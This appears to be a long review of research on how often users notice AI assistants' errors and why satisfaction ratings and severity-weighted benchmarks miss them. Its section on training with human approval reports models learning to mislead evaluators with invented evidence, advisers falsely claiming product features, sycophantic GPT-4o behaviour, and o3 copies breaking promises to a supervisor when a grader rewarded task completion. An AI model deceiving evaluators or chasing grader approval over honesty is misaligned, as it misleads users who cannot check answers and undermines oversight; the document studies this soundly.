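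Fifteen of the 18 errors that the researchers observed were in visual tasks, such as a missing chart, a wrong data point or the wrong colour in a cell. Participants missed roughly half of the visual errors. The share was the same in the grocery experiment, but that is probably a coincidence, because the task was very different and participants missed only seven or eight errors here. The more useful result is that participants missed these errors despite being careful. They all said they never fully trusted the AI, and nine had passed the output to a second model. Perera and colleagues found that agreement between models sometimes produced false confidence, because models tend to fail in similar ways.

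*More Than Just Access* (2026) reports that blind and low-vision people found verification easiest when they had background knowledge of the content. One participant used their own expertise to catch a wrong measurement that the system had not flagged.

### Children and teenagers

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) is the closest thing to a full planted-error experiment with young people. Pupils in their last year of secondary school solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations, so they detected at most about 48%. The true figure may be lower, because a pupil could ignore a recommendation without noticing an error. An assistant that is wrong half the time should also make people warier than one that is wrong occasionally.

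In *The Illusion of Understanding*, Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues (2025) gave 63 French pupils aged 14 and 15 six science problems and access to ChatGPT 3.5. The pupils rated every reply on a three-point scale, and the researchers separately judged whether it was a deep or shallow explanation. Pupils found 75.9% of the good replies useful, and 71.4% of the poor ones. Their average sensitivity to the difference was 0.07, or practically zero.

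The figure of under 29% is not an error detection rate, because a "poor" reply here was vague, generic or circular, and not necessarily false. The analysis also counted the middle rating as acceptance, although that rating meant a reply was general or incomplete. Pupils who accurately gave a vague reply the middle rating were therefore recorded as fooled. Merging the top two ratings could also hide pupils who gave vague replies a 2 and good ones a 3, so the true sensitivity may be higher than zero.

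Only 14 of the 63 pupils asked ChatGPT any follow-up question during the session. Even when pupils correctly rated a reply as unsatisfactory, they followed it up less than a third of the time. Pupils who felt more confident about a topic beforehand were, if anything, worse at judging the replies, though their confidence may not have reflected how much they knew. In *Generative AI as a lab partner* (2024), a case study of a high-school physics lab, most groups seemed to take ChatGPT's answers as true, and a group that knew almost nothing about sound waves had little basis for challenging them.

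Evidence on whether younger children notice errors is thin, and much of it measures how errors affect trust instead. *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* describes the classic design, in which two informants name familiar objects, one always correctly and the other always wrongly. Preschoolers then prefer to learn new things from the accurate informant. The objects have to be familiar for the child to tell who is wrong, so these experiments start from errors the child can already detect.

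Children do rather well within that limit. In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* (2024), 168 children aged four to seven and 168 adults played a word-guessing game with a human or robot partner that answered correctly at first and then started making mistakes. The children were more sceptical of the inaccurate robots than the adults were. The experiments mentioned earlier, in which four-year-olds did rudimentary fact-checking, were similar. Neuroscience News reports that they involved 122 children aged four to seven, who in one experiment read an e-book of true and false statements about animals. These results don't show that children would notice errors about unfamiliar subjects, such as a wrong date for a battle they had never heard of.

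One student poster, *Age Related Differences in Children's Recognition of Errors made by AI Chatbots*, describes a direct test of error-spotting with a chatbot. Children aged 7 to 14 looked for a grammatical mistake made by an informant, which was sometimes a chatbot, and older children did better. But a child can check grammar from the sentence alone, and the study was unfinished, with only 149 of a planned 288 responses collected. There seems to be no published data on how often children under 13 notice factual errors by chatbots. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* points out that most existing scales for measuring trust were designed for adults, so questionnaires do not fill the gap.

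### Physicians given partly wrong answers

If users miss errors because they lack knowledge, experts should catch most errors in their own field. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each question, they saw the answer from an assistant called CORA, along with the guideline and textbook passages it cited. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model, and the researchers did not plant errors in its answers.

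Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA, and only one physician did worse with it than without. Chanda and colleagues looked separately at the 48 decisions in which the physician had been right and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their right answer in 64.6% of these.

The 64.6% figure leaves out the cases in which the physician did not know the answer either, so it is not a detection rate. Readers can calculate the number of those cases from the paper's counts.

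| Physician's first answer | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 473 decisions, 467 ended right | 48 decisions, 31 ended right |
| Wrong | 171 decisions, 110 ended right | 44 decisions, none ended right |

CORA was wrong in 92 decisions. Physicians would have got 48 of these right on their own (52%) and got 31 right after seeing its answer (34%). When the physician's own answer and CORA's were both wrong, the physician never ended up with the right one. Some of those physicians may still have rejected CORA's answer for a different wrong one, so 34% is a minimum for the detection rate. When CORA was right, physicians ended up with a different answer in 67 of 644 decisions, a false-alarm rate of about 10%. In six of those, they dropped a right answer that CORA agreed with, possibly by accident.

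Expertise helps people notice errors mainly when they already have the right answer, and even then it fails about a third of the time. A patient asking about a rash usually has no answer of their own, so they are in the same position as the physicians in the bottom right of the table.

Physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the cited passages supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the physicians' own ratings defined the two groups, so the experiment can't prove that the citations changed their minds. A physician already inclined to switch might have read the passages more generously. Still, citations are supposed to help readers catch mistakes, and these physicians missed more of them when they thought a citation supported the wrong answer.

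The artificial setting probably made physicians less likely to notice errors in some ways and more likely in others. The researchers asked them not to consult colleagues or books, which removed the checks they would normally use. But the physicians also had to commit to an answer and then examine the evidence, and a busy clinic doesn't always allow that much care.

### Warnings, training and consent

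There is little good evidence that telling people some answers are wrong helps them notice which ones. Puppart and Aru gave half of their pupils a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails, and how to use it properly. The text did not significantly reduce how often pupils adopted wrong recommendations, so the detection rate hardly changed. According to a summary of the experiment, it also made pupils more likely to disregard correct recommendations, which raised the false-alarm rate.

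An experiment with adults supports the same conclusion. According to TRR 318, a German research centre, the psychologists Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau gave participants AI advice on classifying images and made the advice worse as the session went on. Urging participants to be distrustful did not improve their performance and tended to lower it.

Practice may help users notice errors more than warnings do. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a two-hour workshop where French pupils aged 13 to 15 practised judging an AI's replies and improving their questions. Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a question for each problem, and half of the suggestions left out important information. Trained pupils accepted 51.5% of these defective suggestions,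 while untrained pupils accepted 66.7%. After accepting one, trained pupils asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for untrained pupils. Trained pupils were also better at judging whether the chatbot's replies were correct, and were not reliably more likely to reject good suggestions.

The result is encouraging but not conclusive. The timetable determined which group each class joined, so the groups may have differed from the start. In addition, 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test. The final scores differed by only about one point out of 20. The defective questions led to generic or incomplete replies, which are easier to recognise than fluent but false ones.

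Warning participants that an answer may be false changes the behaviour under study, and ordinary users get no such reminder before each answer. Withholding the warning, however, means deceiving people, and the people of most interest are those least able to discover the deception. Chanda and colleagues did not mention in their invitations that CORA would be wrong on some questions, and physicians never learned which of its recommendations were correct. The risk was low because the study used published exam questions and involved no patients, though a physician could have gone home believing a wrong answer that a textbook passage seemed to confirm.

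Clerc and colleagues obtained consent from parents and agreement from the pupils, and withheld only the fact that some of the suggested questions were deliberately weak. A similar approach should work for most planted-error studies. The consent form can say that the assistant makes mistakes without saying how many or where. Before participants leave, the researcher can go through every planted error with them, which matters most with children, who might otherwise repeat a false fact at school. If the task involves medicines, the boxes should be empty. Planting errors in a live product that people use for their own medicines or letters would be indefensible, because nobody would be there to stop them acting on an error.

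Waiting for natural errors, as Hong and Kacorri did, avoids deceiving participants but gives up control. Their participants encountered different numbers of errors, and the researchers had to check the photographs by hand to find out which labels were wrong. Collecting ordinary use, as in the two-week study of blind people's questions to a GPT-4o app, is even more natural, but the conversation records show that the assistant made an error and often not whether the user noticed it.

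## Why satisfaction and trust ratings miss undetected errors

An error can lower a user's rating only if the user knows about or suspects it when giving the rating. Someone who is wrongly told "200 mg" and believes it will rate the answer just as they would have rated the correct one. Ratings are still appealing because they cost almost nothing to collect, while experiments that measure detection rates are slow and expensive, and because a satisfied user looks like good evidence that the assistant worked.

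Errors therefore affect the average rating roughly like this:

**average rating = rating when nothing seems wrong − (error rate × share noticed before rating × points lost per noticed error)**

Suppose one assistant gets 5% of its answers wrong and its users notice 80% of those errors. Another gets 20% wrong, but its errors sound plausible and users notice only 10% of them. If users give 4.5 out of 5 when nothing seems wrong and take off three points for an error they notice, the first assistant averages 4.38 and the second 4.44. The second has the better rating, although its users believe eighteen times as many wrong answers.

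An experiment suggests that people start out relying heavily on AI assistants and rely on them less only after seeing evidence of mistakes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 hard two-choice questions and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. Some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they relied on the accurate assistant 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the inaccurate assistant persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the accurate one. People tend to get these questions wrong, so participants had little knowledge to check the advice against.

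### Two weeks of ratings from blind users

The diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, the source of the wrong-dose example, is especially useful here because it includes both users' ratings and a separate check of the answers. Of the 20 participants, 13 were blind and 7 had low vision, and all had used a similar app before. They took a photograph, heard a one-sentence description from GPT-4o (the August 2024 version), and could then ask questions about the photograph. In a short survey, they rated their satisfaction with the information and their trust in it on five-point scales.

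Participants made 551 entries, 446 of them with a completed survey, and asked 626 follow-up questions. The researchers compared the app's output with the photographs. A description scored 3 if it contained nothing false, 2 if it contained one false detail, and 1 if it contained two or more. The average score was 2.91.

The researchers first decided whether the photograph held enough evidence to answer each follow-up question. A photograph can show whether a cat is asleep, for example, but not what emotion it is feeling. They judged 549 questions answerable and sorted the app's replies to these into seven groups.

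| Reply | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Correct | 311 |
| Incomplete, but nothing false | 35 |
| Partly false | 43 |
| Wholly false | 79 |
| Declined to answer | 59 |
| Ignored the question | 4 |
| No reply because of a technical failure | 18 |

The two false groups together make up 22.2% of the questions, and the app declined to answer another 10.8%. About one in four of the answers it gave (122 of 468) contained something false.

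Satisfaction nevertheless averaged 4.13 out of 5 and trust 3.76. Of the 446 rated entries, only 31 got a 1 or 2 for satisfaction and only 26 for trust. These counts don't correspond exactly to the 122 false replies, because one entry could contain several false replies and some entries had no rating. A user might also notice an error and still give a 3.

Low satisfaction ratings often followed an answer that the user knew was wrong, such as the airplane seat number that caused confusion during boarding. If the survey had come before boarding, the same answer might well have got a 5. Low trust ratings typically came from users who had checked the answer at once, by acting on it or asking a sighted person. One participant followed directions to a button on a car stereo and found that it was somewhere else.

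The problem is clearest in text reading, the task with the most false replies. Participants were dissatisfied with it more often than with most other tasks, but the researchers attribute this to unpredictable refusals and to the app reading some labels in full while arbitrarily summarising others. A blind user can notice both of these behaviours but can't easily detect a wrong address or cooking time.

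The paper breaks the ratings down by task and location, not by whether the replies were true. It doesn't make the most useful comparison, between entries with a false reply that the user missed and entries with only true replies, so it is strong evidence that satisfaction and errors can coexist but weaker evidence of how little each error affected the ratings.

The high ratings were also partly deserved. Most descriptions were accurate, and users asked no follow-up questions in about a third of entries. In the same team's earlier diary study, an app with an older captioning model scored only 1.96 out of 3 for accuracy and 2.76 out of 5 for satisfaction. The two studies had different participants and apps, but ratings seem to reflect large improvements in accuracy. They are much less useful for estimating how many errors remain once the obvious ones are gone.

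Ratings can also stay high because users check less. One participant gradually stopped cross-checking the app because it had seemed accurate so often.

The study has several limitations. All the participants were experienced users, who may catch more errors than beginners. They knew the researchers were recording their conversations, and they were told not to make critical decisions based only on the app. That instruction may have made them more careful or steered them away from risky uses. The results come from one app and one model, and participants contributed from 5 to 62 entries each, so a few people account for much of the data. Newer models probably make fewer errors, but that alone would not make the remaining ones easier to notice.

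### Physicians and laypeople rating the same answers

Sighted people also give good ratings to work they lack the expertise to judge. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), people with little charting experience used ChatGPT to make charts. They rated their satisfaction at 3.93 out of 5, although the charts averaged 2.4 design flaws. The researchers found only three attempts to verify the data, and participants tended to react only when something looked wrong.

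Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) compared expert and lay ratings in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*. They collected one answer each from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 to 30 medical questions posted on Reddit. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated all 90 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

| Average rating, 1 to 5 | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
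|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Laypeople: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Laypeople: clear steps to take | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Laypeople: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

The physicians' ratings of the best and worst chatbots differed by 0.54 points on accuracy and 1.21 on completeness. The laypeople's ratings of them differed by only 0.15 on trustworthiness. The physicians flagged almost no invented facts, so omissions may account for much of the difference between the chatbots. A patient who doesn't know what a good answer should contain is unlikely to notice an omission.

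Afolabi and colleagues say the lay ratings differed little between the chatbots. That is true for trustworthiness, but laypeople clearly preferred ChatGPT for the steps it gave them, and their ratings of these steps put the three chatbots in the same order as the physicians' accuracy ratings. Within each chatbot's 30 answers, however, clear steps had almost no relationship with accuracy (correlations from −0.19 to 0.11), so the rating could help someone choose a chatbot but not spot its bad answers.

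Trustworthiness ratings correlated somewhat with accuracy for Gemini's answers (0.47), but hardly at all for Claude's (0.12) or ChatGPT's (0.03). With only 30 answers per chatbot, these differences may be partly due to chance.

The comparison was small, and the physicians agreed with one another only moderately. The laypeople were 25 years old on average, all were university students or graduates, and they were judging other people's symptoms rather than their own. The researchers capped the length of Claude's answers, which may have lowered its completeness scores. The two groups rated different qualities, so the table can't show how laypeople would have scored accuracy.

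### Training assistants on approval

Ratings also shape the assistants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a set of answers and a second model learns to predict their judgements. Training then adjusts the assistant to produce answers that the second model scores highly. An error that the raters miss gets the same reward as a correct answer, so training can raise the score by making errors rarer or by making them harder to notice.

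Suppose a label is too blurred to read, and an assistant guessing the strength printed on it would be right 30% of the time. Raters approve any answer they believe, and they approve half of the replies that admit the label is unreadable. If they notice only 10% of the wrong guesses, they approve 93% of all guesses, so training on their ratings rewards guessing. If they notice 90% of the wrong guesses, they approve only 37% of all guesses, and training rewards admitting that the label is unreadable.

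*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens with real evaluators. The researchers trained a small Llama 2 model to answer questions about long passages and a small DeepSeek model to write programs. They trained one version of the reading model on general preferences between chatbot answers and another on people's judgements of this task. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each reading answer and ten minutes for each program.

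| Task | Rise in approval after training | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific judgements | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose while correctness barely improved. In the programming task, the error detection rate fell from about 70% to 52%, and it fell by more in both reading tasks. Evaluators spent as much time on the trained models' answers as on the earlier ones, so carelessness doesn't explain the change.

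The trained reading model supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests the evaluators tended to write. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

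The models were small even for 2024, and the time limits made errors harder to catch. But a rushed evaluator is a fairly good stand-in for a user who has no independent way to check answers. The programming result is less direct evidence about human feedback because the training reward was an automated imitation of how people test programs, although real people did the final judging in every task.

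Ratings can also miss errors when users give them before seeing the results of the advice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained small Llama models as shopping advisers, with another AI model playing the customer. When the customer rated the advice immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the actual value of the purchases fell. One adviser falsely said that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted. When the customer saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating, training produced advisers that said none of the televisions had it. A follow-up study with human participants also favoured the advisers trained on delayed ratings. Delaying the rating works only if the outcome reveals the error. A buyer will eventually notice that a television lacks 8K, but a patient who took the wrong dose may never connect it with feeling unwell.

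In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that training for the update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

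Ratings then failed a second time, as a release test. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, and OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users. It began rolling the update back on April 28, three days after completing the release. User feedback helped expose the problem, since people can notice flattery when they read it. An update that made wrong doses sound more convincing might have lasted much longer, because users who can't check a dose have no easy way to notice the error.

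Newer research tests whether models learn to follow the grader, the process that scores their answers during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) used copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The researchers trained some copies further on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others on documents saying the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although breaking the promise would let it complete a coding task.

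A copy from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For an early copy, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late copy's honesty therefore depended much more on what the documents said about the grader. The trend was weaker on some other coding tasks.

This is less direct evidence about patients or blind users than the experiment by Wen and colleagues. The grader was an automated process, most of the tasks involved code, and the copies were not released products. But Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that follows a flawed grader will prioritize looking correct over being correct. A human grader who can't see the label can't tell a plausible dose from the right one.

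Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback is a likely reason GPT-4o described photographs well but answered follow-up questions badly. They also note that blind people have little representation in the training process. Their study didn't test this explanation, and some errors may come from difficulty reading small or curved text. Training that rewards human approval could still explain why the app gave a confident answer instead of saying the text was unreadable.

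### What ratings measure well

Ratings are still useful because users are the best judges of how much effort an assistant takes to use. One participant in the diary study reported no errors but said that getting all the information felt "like pulling teeth". Neither an accuracy score nor a panel of experts reading the answers afterwards would have revealed this problem.

The same participant objected when the app called a scene a "warm setting", because she did not want it telling her how to feel. Other participants also preferred a neutral tone. People can judge whether a description is patronising or too long without seeing the photograph.

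Laypeople also know what they can understand and act on. ChatGPT-5 answers that physicians considered more accurate tended to be harder for laypeople to follow (correlation −0.37). A correct answer may do little good if the patient can't follow it, and physicians can't easily tell when this happens because they understand the terminology.

Low ratings are more informative about accuracy than high ones. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so evaluators can use low ratings to find failures worth investigating. A high rating may mean that the answer was right or that the user never found out it was wrong. Asking users whether and how they checked the answer would help separate these cases. Researchers who know the correct answers can also collect ratings before and after revealing them. The drop in ratings shows how much of the original satisfaction depended on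 users not knowing about the errors.

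## Weighting errors by the harm they can do

A severity-weighted score counts a wrong dose for more than a wrong shirt colour. Evaluators build one in four steps:

1. Define the types of error, including things the answer should have said but didn't.
2. Give each type a weight.
3. Multiply the number of errors of each type by its weight, and add up the results.
4. Normalise the total, for instance by dividing it by the number of words or by the best possible score, so that tests of different sizes are comparable.

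The weights get most of the attention, but the normalising step can change the result just as much.

### Translation

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a framework for marking errors in translations. An annotator who knows both languages marks each error, names its type, such as mistranslation or grammar, and judges its severity. A minor error is noticeable but leaves the meaning intact, a major one changes or obscures the meaning, and a critical one could harm someone's health, finances or legal position. These errors usually get weights of 1, 5 and 25, respectively.

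Suppose a German medicine leaflet contains the sentence "Nehmen Sie einmal täglich eine Tablette nach dem Essen ein, jedoch nicht während der Schwangerschaft" ("Take one tablet once a day after food, but not during pregnancy"), and a machine translates it as "Take one tablets once a day before food, including during pregnancy."

| Error | Severity | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| "one tablets" | minor | 1 |
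| "before food" instead of "after food" | major | 5 |
| "including during pregnancy" instead of "but not during pregnancy" | critical | 25 |

The total is 31. A common way to normalise it is 100 × (1 − total ÷ number of words). This 15-word German sentence scores −107. If the sentence is in a 500-word leaflet with no other errors, the leaflet scores 93.8, compared with 98.8 without the critical error. A leaflet that tells pregnant women to take a medicine they should avoid therefore gets a nearly perfect score. For this reason, translation buyers often reject any text with a critical error, whatever its score.

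The weights also differ between users of the framework. Researchers at Google popularised a version that has no critical level and reserves the weight of 25 for text so bad that it isn't a translation. Under that version, the pregnancy error counts as major and the leaflet scores 97.8.

Readers who know only English would probably notice "one tablets" and might become suspicious, but "including during pregnancy" is correct English, so they would have no such reason for suspicion. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, 2025) reports that errors in fluency tend to lower users' trust more than errors in meaning, although errors in meaning can mislead them more. The error with the largest weight in this sentence is therefore also the one readers are least likely to notice, and an MQM score captures only the weight.

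### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) scores free-text answers in conversations about health. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese clinical cases, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with positive points for good advice and negative points for harmful or otherwise unwanted content. An AI grader decides whether the answer meets each criterion.

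*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the calculation:

**score = points for all criteria met, including negative ones ÷ sum of all positive points**

A single answer can score below zero. Evaluators average the scores of all the answers and only then limit the result to between 0 and 100%.

Suppose a parent asks what to give a child with a fever. Aspirin can cause a rare but potentially fatal illness in children. The criteria and points below are invented.

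| Criterion | Points | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists warning signs that need urgent care | +8 | met | not met |
| Gives the right paracetamol dose for the child's weight | +6 | met | met |
| Advises giving fluids | +4 | met | not met |
| Uses plain language | +2 | met | met |
| Suggests aspirin as an alternative | −10 | met | not met |
| **Score** | | **10 ÷ 20 = 50%** | **8 ÷ 20 = 40%** |

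The long answer scores higher even though it recommends aspirin and gets the largest penalty available. *ClinConsensus* describes this kind of scoring as compensatory, because good advice can make up for bad. One could defend the ranking because leaving out the warning signs, as the short answer does, might also kill a child. The scoring is harder to defend if the physicians list another 20 points' worth of good advice and the long answer includes all of it. Its score then rises to 30 ÷ 40, or 75%. The aspirin is just as dangerous, but it now lowers the score by 25 percentage points instead of 50.

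*WHBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about women's health, penalizes safety failures more than poor formatting. Its designers say this prevents a well-formatted but dangerous answer from scoring well, but the size of the penalties doesn't guarantee that. One safety criterion is worth +6 if the answer passes and −5 if it fails, on a scale from −58 to +92. An answer that failed only this criterion would lose 11 of the 150 points and still score about 93%. A dangerous answer would probably fail other criteria too, but then those criteria would do more than the penalty to keep its score low.

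The latest version, HealthBench Professional (2026), consists of 525 conversations that physicians wrote while testing a chat assistant for clinicians. In about a third of them, the physicians deliberately tried to make the assistant fail. The original HealthBench also includes conversations with lay users, so it is closer to the situation of people who can't check the answers. Heo, Han and colleagues (2026), in *KMed-31B Technical Report*, tested several models on HealthBench Professional, on the hardest 1,000 conversations of the original, and on MedQA, which has multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam.

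| Model, reasoning before it answers | MedQA | HealthBench Professional | HealthBench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.3 | 69.2 | 42.3 |
| GPT-5.6 | 96.4 | 66.5 | 36.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.5 | 49.3 | 23.1 |
| KMed-31B | 94.4 | 59.2 | 51.5 |

The exam no longer separates the first three models, which have nearly the same score on it but differ by up to 20 points on HealthBench Professional. KMed-31B, a much smaller medical model that the researchers built themselves, scores lowest on the exam but highest on HealthBench Hard.

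Part of that lead comes from length, though. Longer answers tend to meet more criteria, so HealthBench Professional also has a length-adjusted score, which the table doesn't use. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), evaluators adjust the individual grades before averaging them. Heo and colleagues report that this adjustment changes the order of the models on HealthBench Hard.

Their training experiments show how large the effect can be. They trained one version of a model to collect points criterion by criterion, and another on an overall grade that the judge gave after reading all the criteria. The first version's answers grew to about twice the length of the second's. On HealthBench Professional, it scored higher than the second without the length adjustment (68.3 against 64.1) but lower with it (44.6 against 53.5). On HealthBench Hard, the adjustment lowered the first version's score from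 56.2 to 3.8. A severity-weighted score that ignores length rewards a model for saying everything that might earn points, so someone using a screen reader has to listen through a long answer to find the one urgent sentence.

### NOHARM

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) asked physicians how much harm each possible recommendation could do, whereas HealthBench's physicians wrote criteria for answers in general. They selected 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, from 4,356 written consultations at Stanford in which a primary care doctor asks a specialist about a patient, and changed details to protect the patients' identities. Eight language models suggested good and bad actions for every case, such as ordering a particular blood test or starting a particular drug, and 4,249 actions remained after duplicates were merged.

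Three physicians independently rated each action from 1 to 9. Their ratings determine whether an assistant should recommend the action and how much an error counts.

| Rating | The error | Harm | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | leaving the action out | severe | 24 |
| 8 | leaving the action out | moderate | 8 |
| 7 | leaving the action out | mild | 1 |
| 4–6 | none, because the action is debatable | – | ⅓ |
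| 3 | recommending the action | mild | 1 |
| 2 | recommending the action | moderate | 8 |
| 1 | recommending the action | severe | 24 |

An AI grader matches the assistant's free-text plan to the list of actions. The main score in the 2026 version is F1, the harmonic mean of weighted precision (the share of the assistant's recommendations that were appropriate) and weighted recall (the share of appropriate actions that the assistant recommended). F1 is low if either one is low.

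Suppose a case has four appropriate actions, rated 9, 8, 7 and 7 and weighted 24, 8, 1 and 1, for a total weight of 34. An assistant recommends the last three and nothing inappropriate. If all actions count equally, its recall is 3 ÷ 4, or 75%, and its F1 is 86%. With the weights, its recall is 10 ÷ 34, or 29%, and its F1 is 45%, because it missed the most important action.

In the 2026 results, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across the AI systems. AMBOSS, a medical software company, reports that its own product, LiSA, had the lowest share. A baseline that recommends nothing had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the AI systems.

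The baseline is also useful for checking the benchmark. In the first version, from December 2025, a similar baseline that only reassured the patient caused severe harm in about 29% of cases. A program that never recommends anything can't have become more dangerous in half a year, so most of the increase must come from changes to the benchmark or the baseline's definition. The percentages work better for comparing systems within one version than for estimating real harm. Wu and colleagues warn against reading them as rates of events in clinics.

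In the first version, ten internists answered 30 of the cases using internet searches and reference works but no AI. Their severity-weighted safety score was 9.7 points below the best model's and 19.2 points above that of the weakest models. For the 2026 version, 101 generalist physicians each wrote plans for six cases, two with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with anything they liked. Access to AI improved their scores, although many of them hardly used it. Their plans often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. If they had added all of its recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than both their original plans and GPT-5.4's, because the doctors and the model tended to miss different things.

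Among the 31 models in the first version, safety scores had no significant correlation with scores on MedQA, a test of medical knowledge. They did correlate with scores on a test of graduate-level science questions (0.61) and with a ranking based on people's preferences between chatbot answers (0.64), but each of these left about 60% of the variation in safety scores unexplained. No outside benchmark significantly predicted whether a model recommended everything important. MedQA scores predicted only how well a model avoided debatable recommendations (0.51). With 31 models, the analysis could have missed moderate correlations, so the results are better evidence that MedQA can't replace a safety test than that the two are unrelated.

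### Errors of omission

Omissions accounted for 76.6% of the severe errors in the first version of NOHARM and more than 80% in the 2026 version. Users can look up a false statement, but they can't see from the text that a needed blood test is missing. Wu and colleagues make the same point about doctors, who can't tell a complete answer from an incomplete one by how it looks.

Much of the 76.6% reflects the design of the test. Because of how the lists of actions were put together, a program that picked actions at random would also have made 63.9% of its severe errors by omission. Omissions are still more common than chance would produce. The AI grader was also strict, and often counted an action as missing if the plan implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a busy doctor might take for granted. A patient is less likely to know that they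 need a repeat test in six weeks if the plan doesn't state it, so strict grading may suit patients better than it suits the doctors the benchmark is meant for.

A score can count omissions and still rank an incomplete answer above a complete one. Suppose a doctor would list five warning signs after a head injury. One assistant lists only four of them, and another lists all five plus two that don't belong. The Jaccard index, a plain overlap score, divides the number of correct items by the total of correct, added and missed items. It gives the first assistant 4 ÷ 5 (80%) and the second 5 ÷ 7 (71%). McKinney and colleagues recommend the Tversky index when one kind of error is worse than the other, because it weights missed and added items separately. If a missed sign counts four times as much as an added one, the first assistant drops to 4 ÷ 8 (50%) and the second stays at 71%.

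Another option is to grade the two kinds of error separately. *IatroBench* (2026) grades harm by omission from 0 to 4 and harm by false or dangerous statements from 0 to 3. Sending people to a service they have already said they can't reach earns a 3 for omission, and refusing to engage at all earns a 4, the worst grade, even if the assistant says nothing false.

### Multiplying severity by difficulty of detection

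None of these three schemes takes into account whether the user would notice the error. Engineers have had a method that does since the late 1940s, when the American military introduced failure mode and effects analysis. A team lists the ways in which a product could fail and ranks each one from 1 to 10 on three scales:

**risk priority number = severity × occurrence × difficulty of detection**

A 10 for detection means nobody is likely to catch the failure in time. The formula has the same three parts as expected harm.

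For an assistant that reads labels to blind users, a team might give a wrong tablet strength 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 8 for detection, which multiply to 144. A garbled brand name might get 2, 9 and 2, which multiply to 36 and sensibly give it a lower priority. But a wrong cooking time might get 3, 8 and 6, which also multiply to 144, and few people would consider it as urgent as the wrong strength.

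The standard criticism is that the three numbers are ranks, and multiplying ranks isn't meaningful. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. On an occurrence scale long used in the car industry, a 2 means about one failure in a million and a 4 means one in 10,000, so a failure that becomes a hundred times as frequent only doubles the risk priority number. In 2019, the car industry's joint American and German handbook replaced the product with a look-up table that considers severity first.

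Evaluators of AI assistants can avoid much of the problem by measuring error rates and detection rates. Both are proportions, so multiplying them is legitimate. Only the third part, severity, is then left to judgement, and its weights must be more than ranks. An error with a weight of 24 counts as 24 times as bad as one with a weight of 1, and whoever chooses the weights should be prepared to defend that ratio.

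### A triage example

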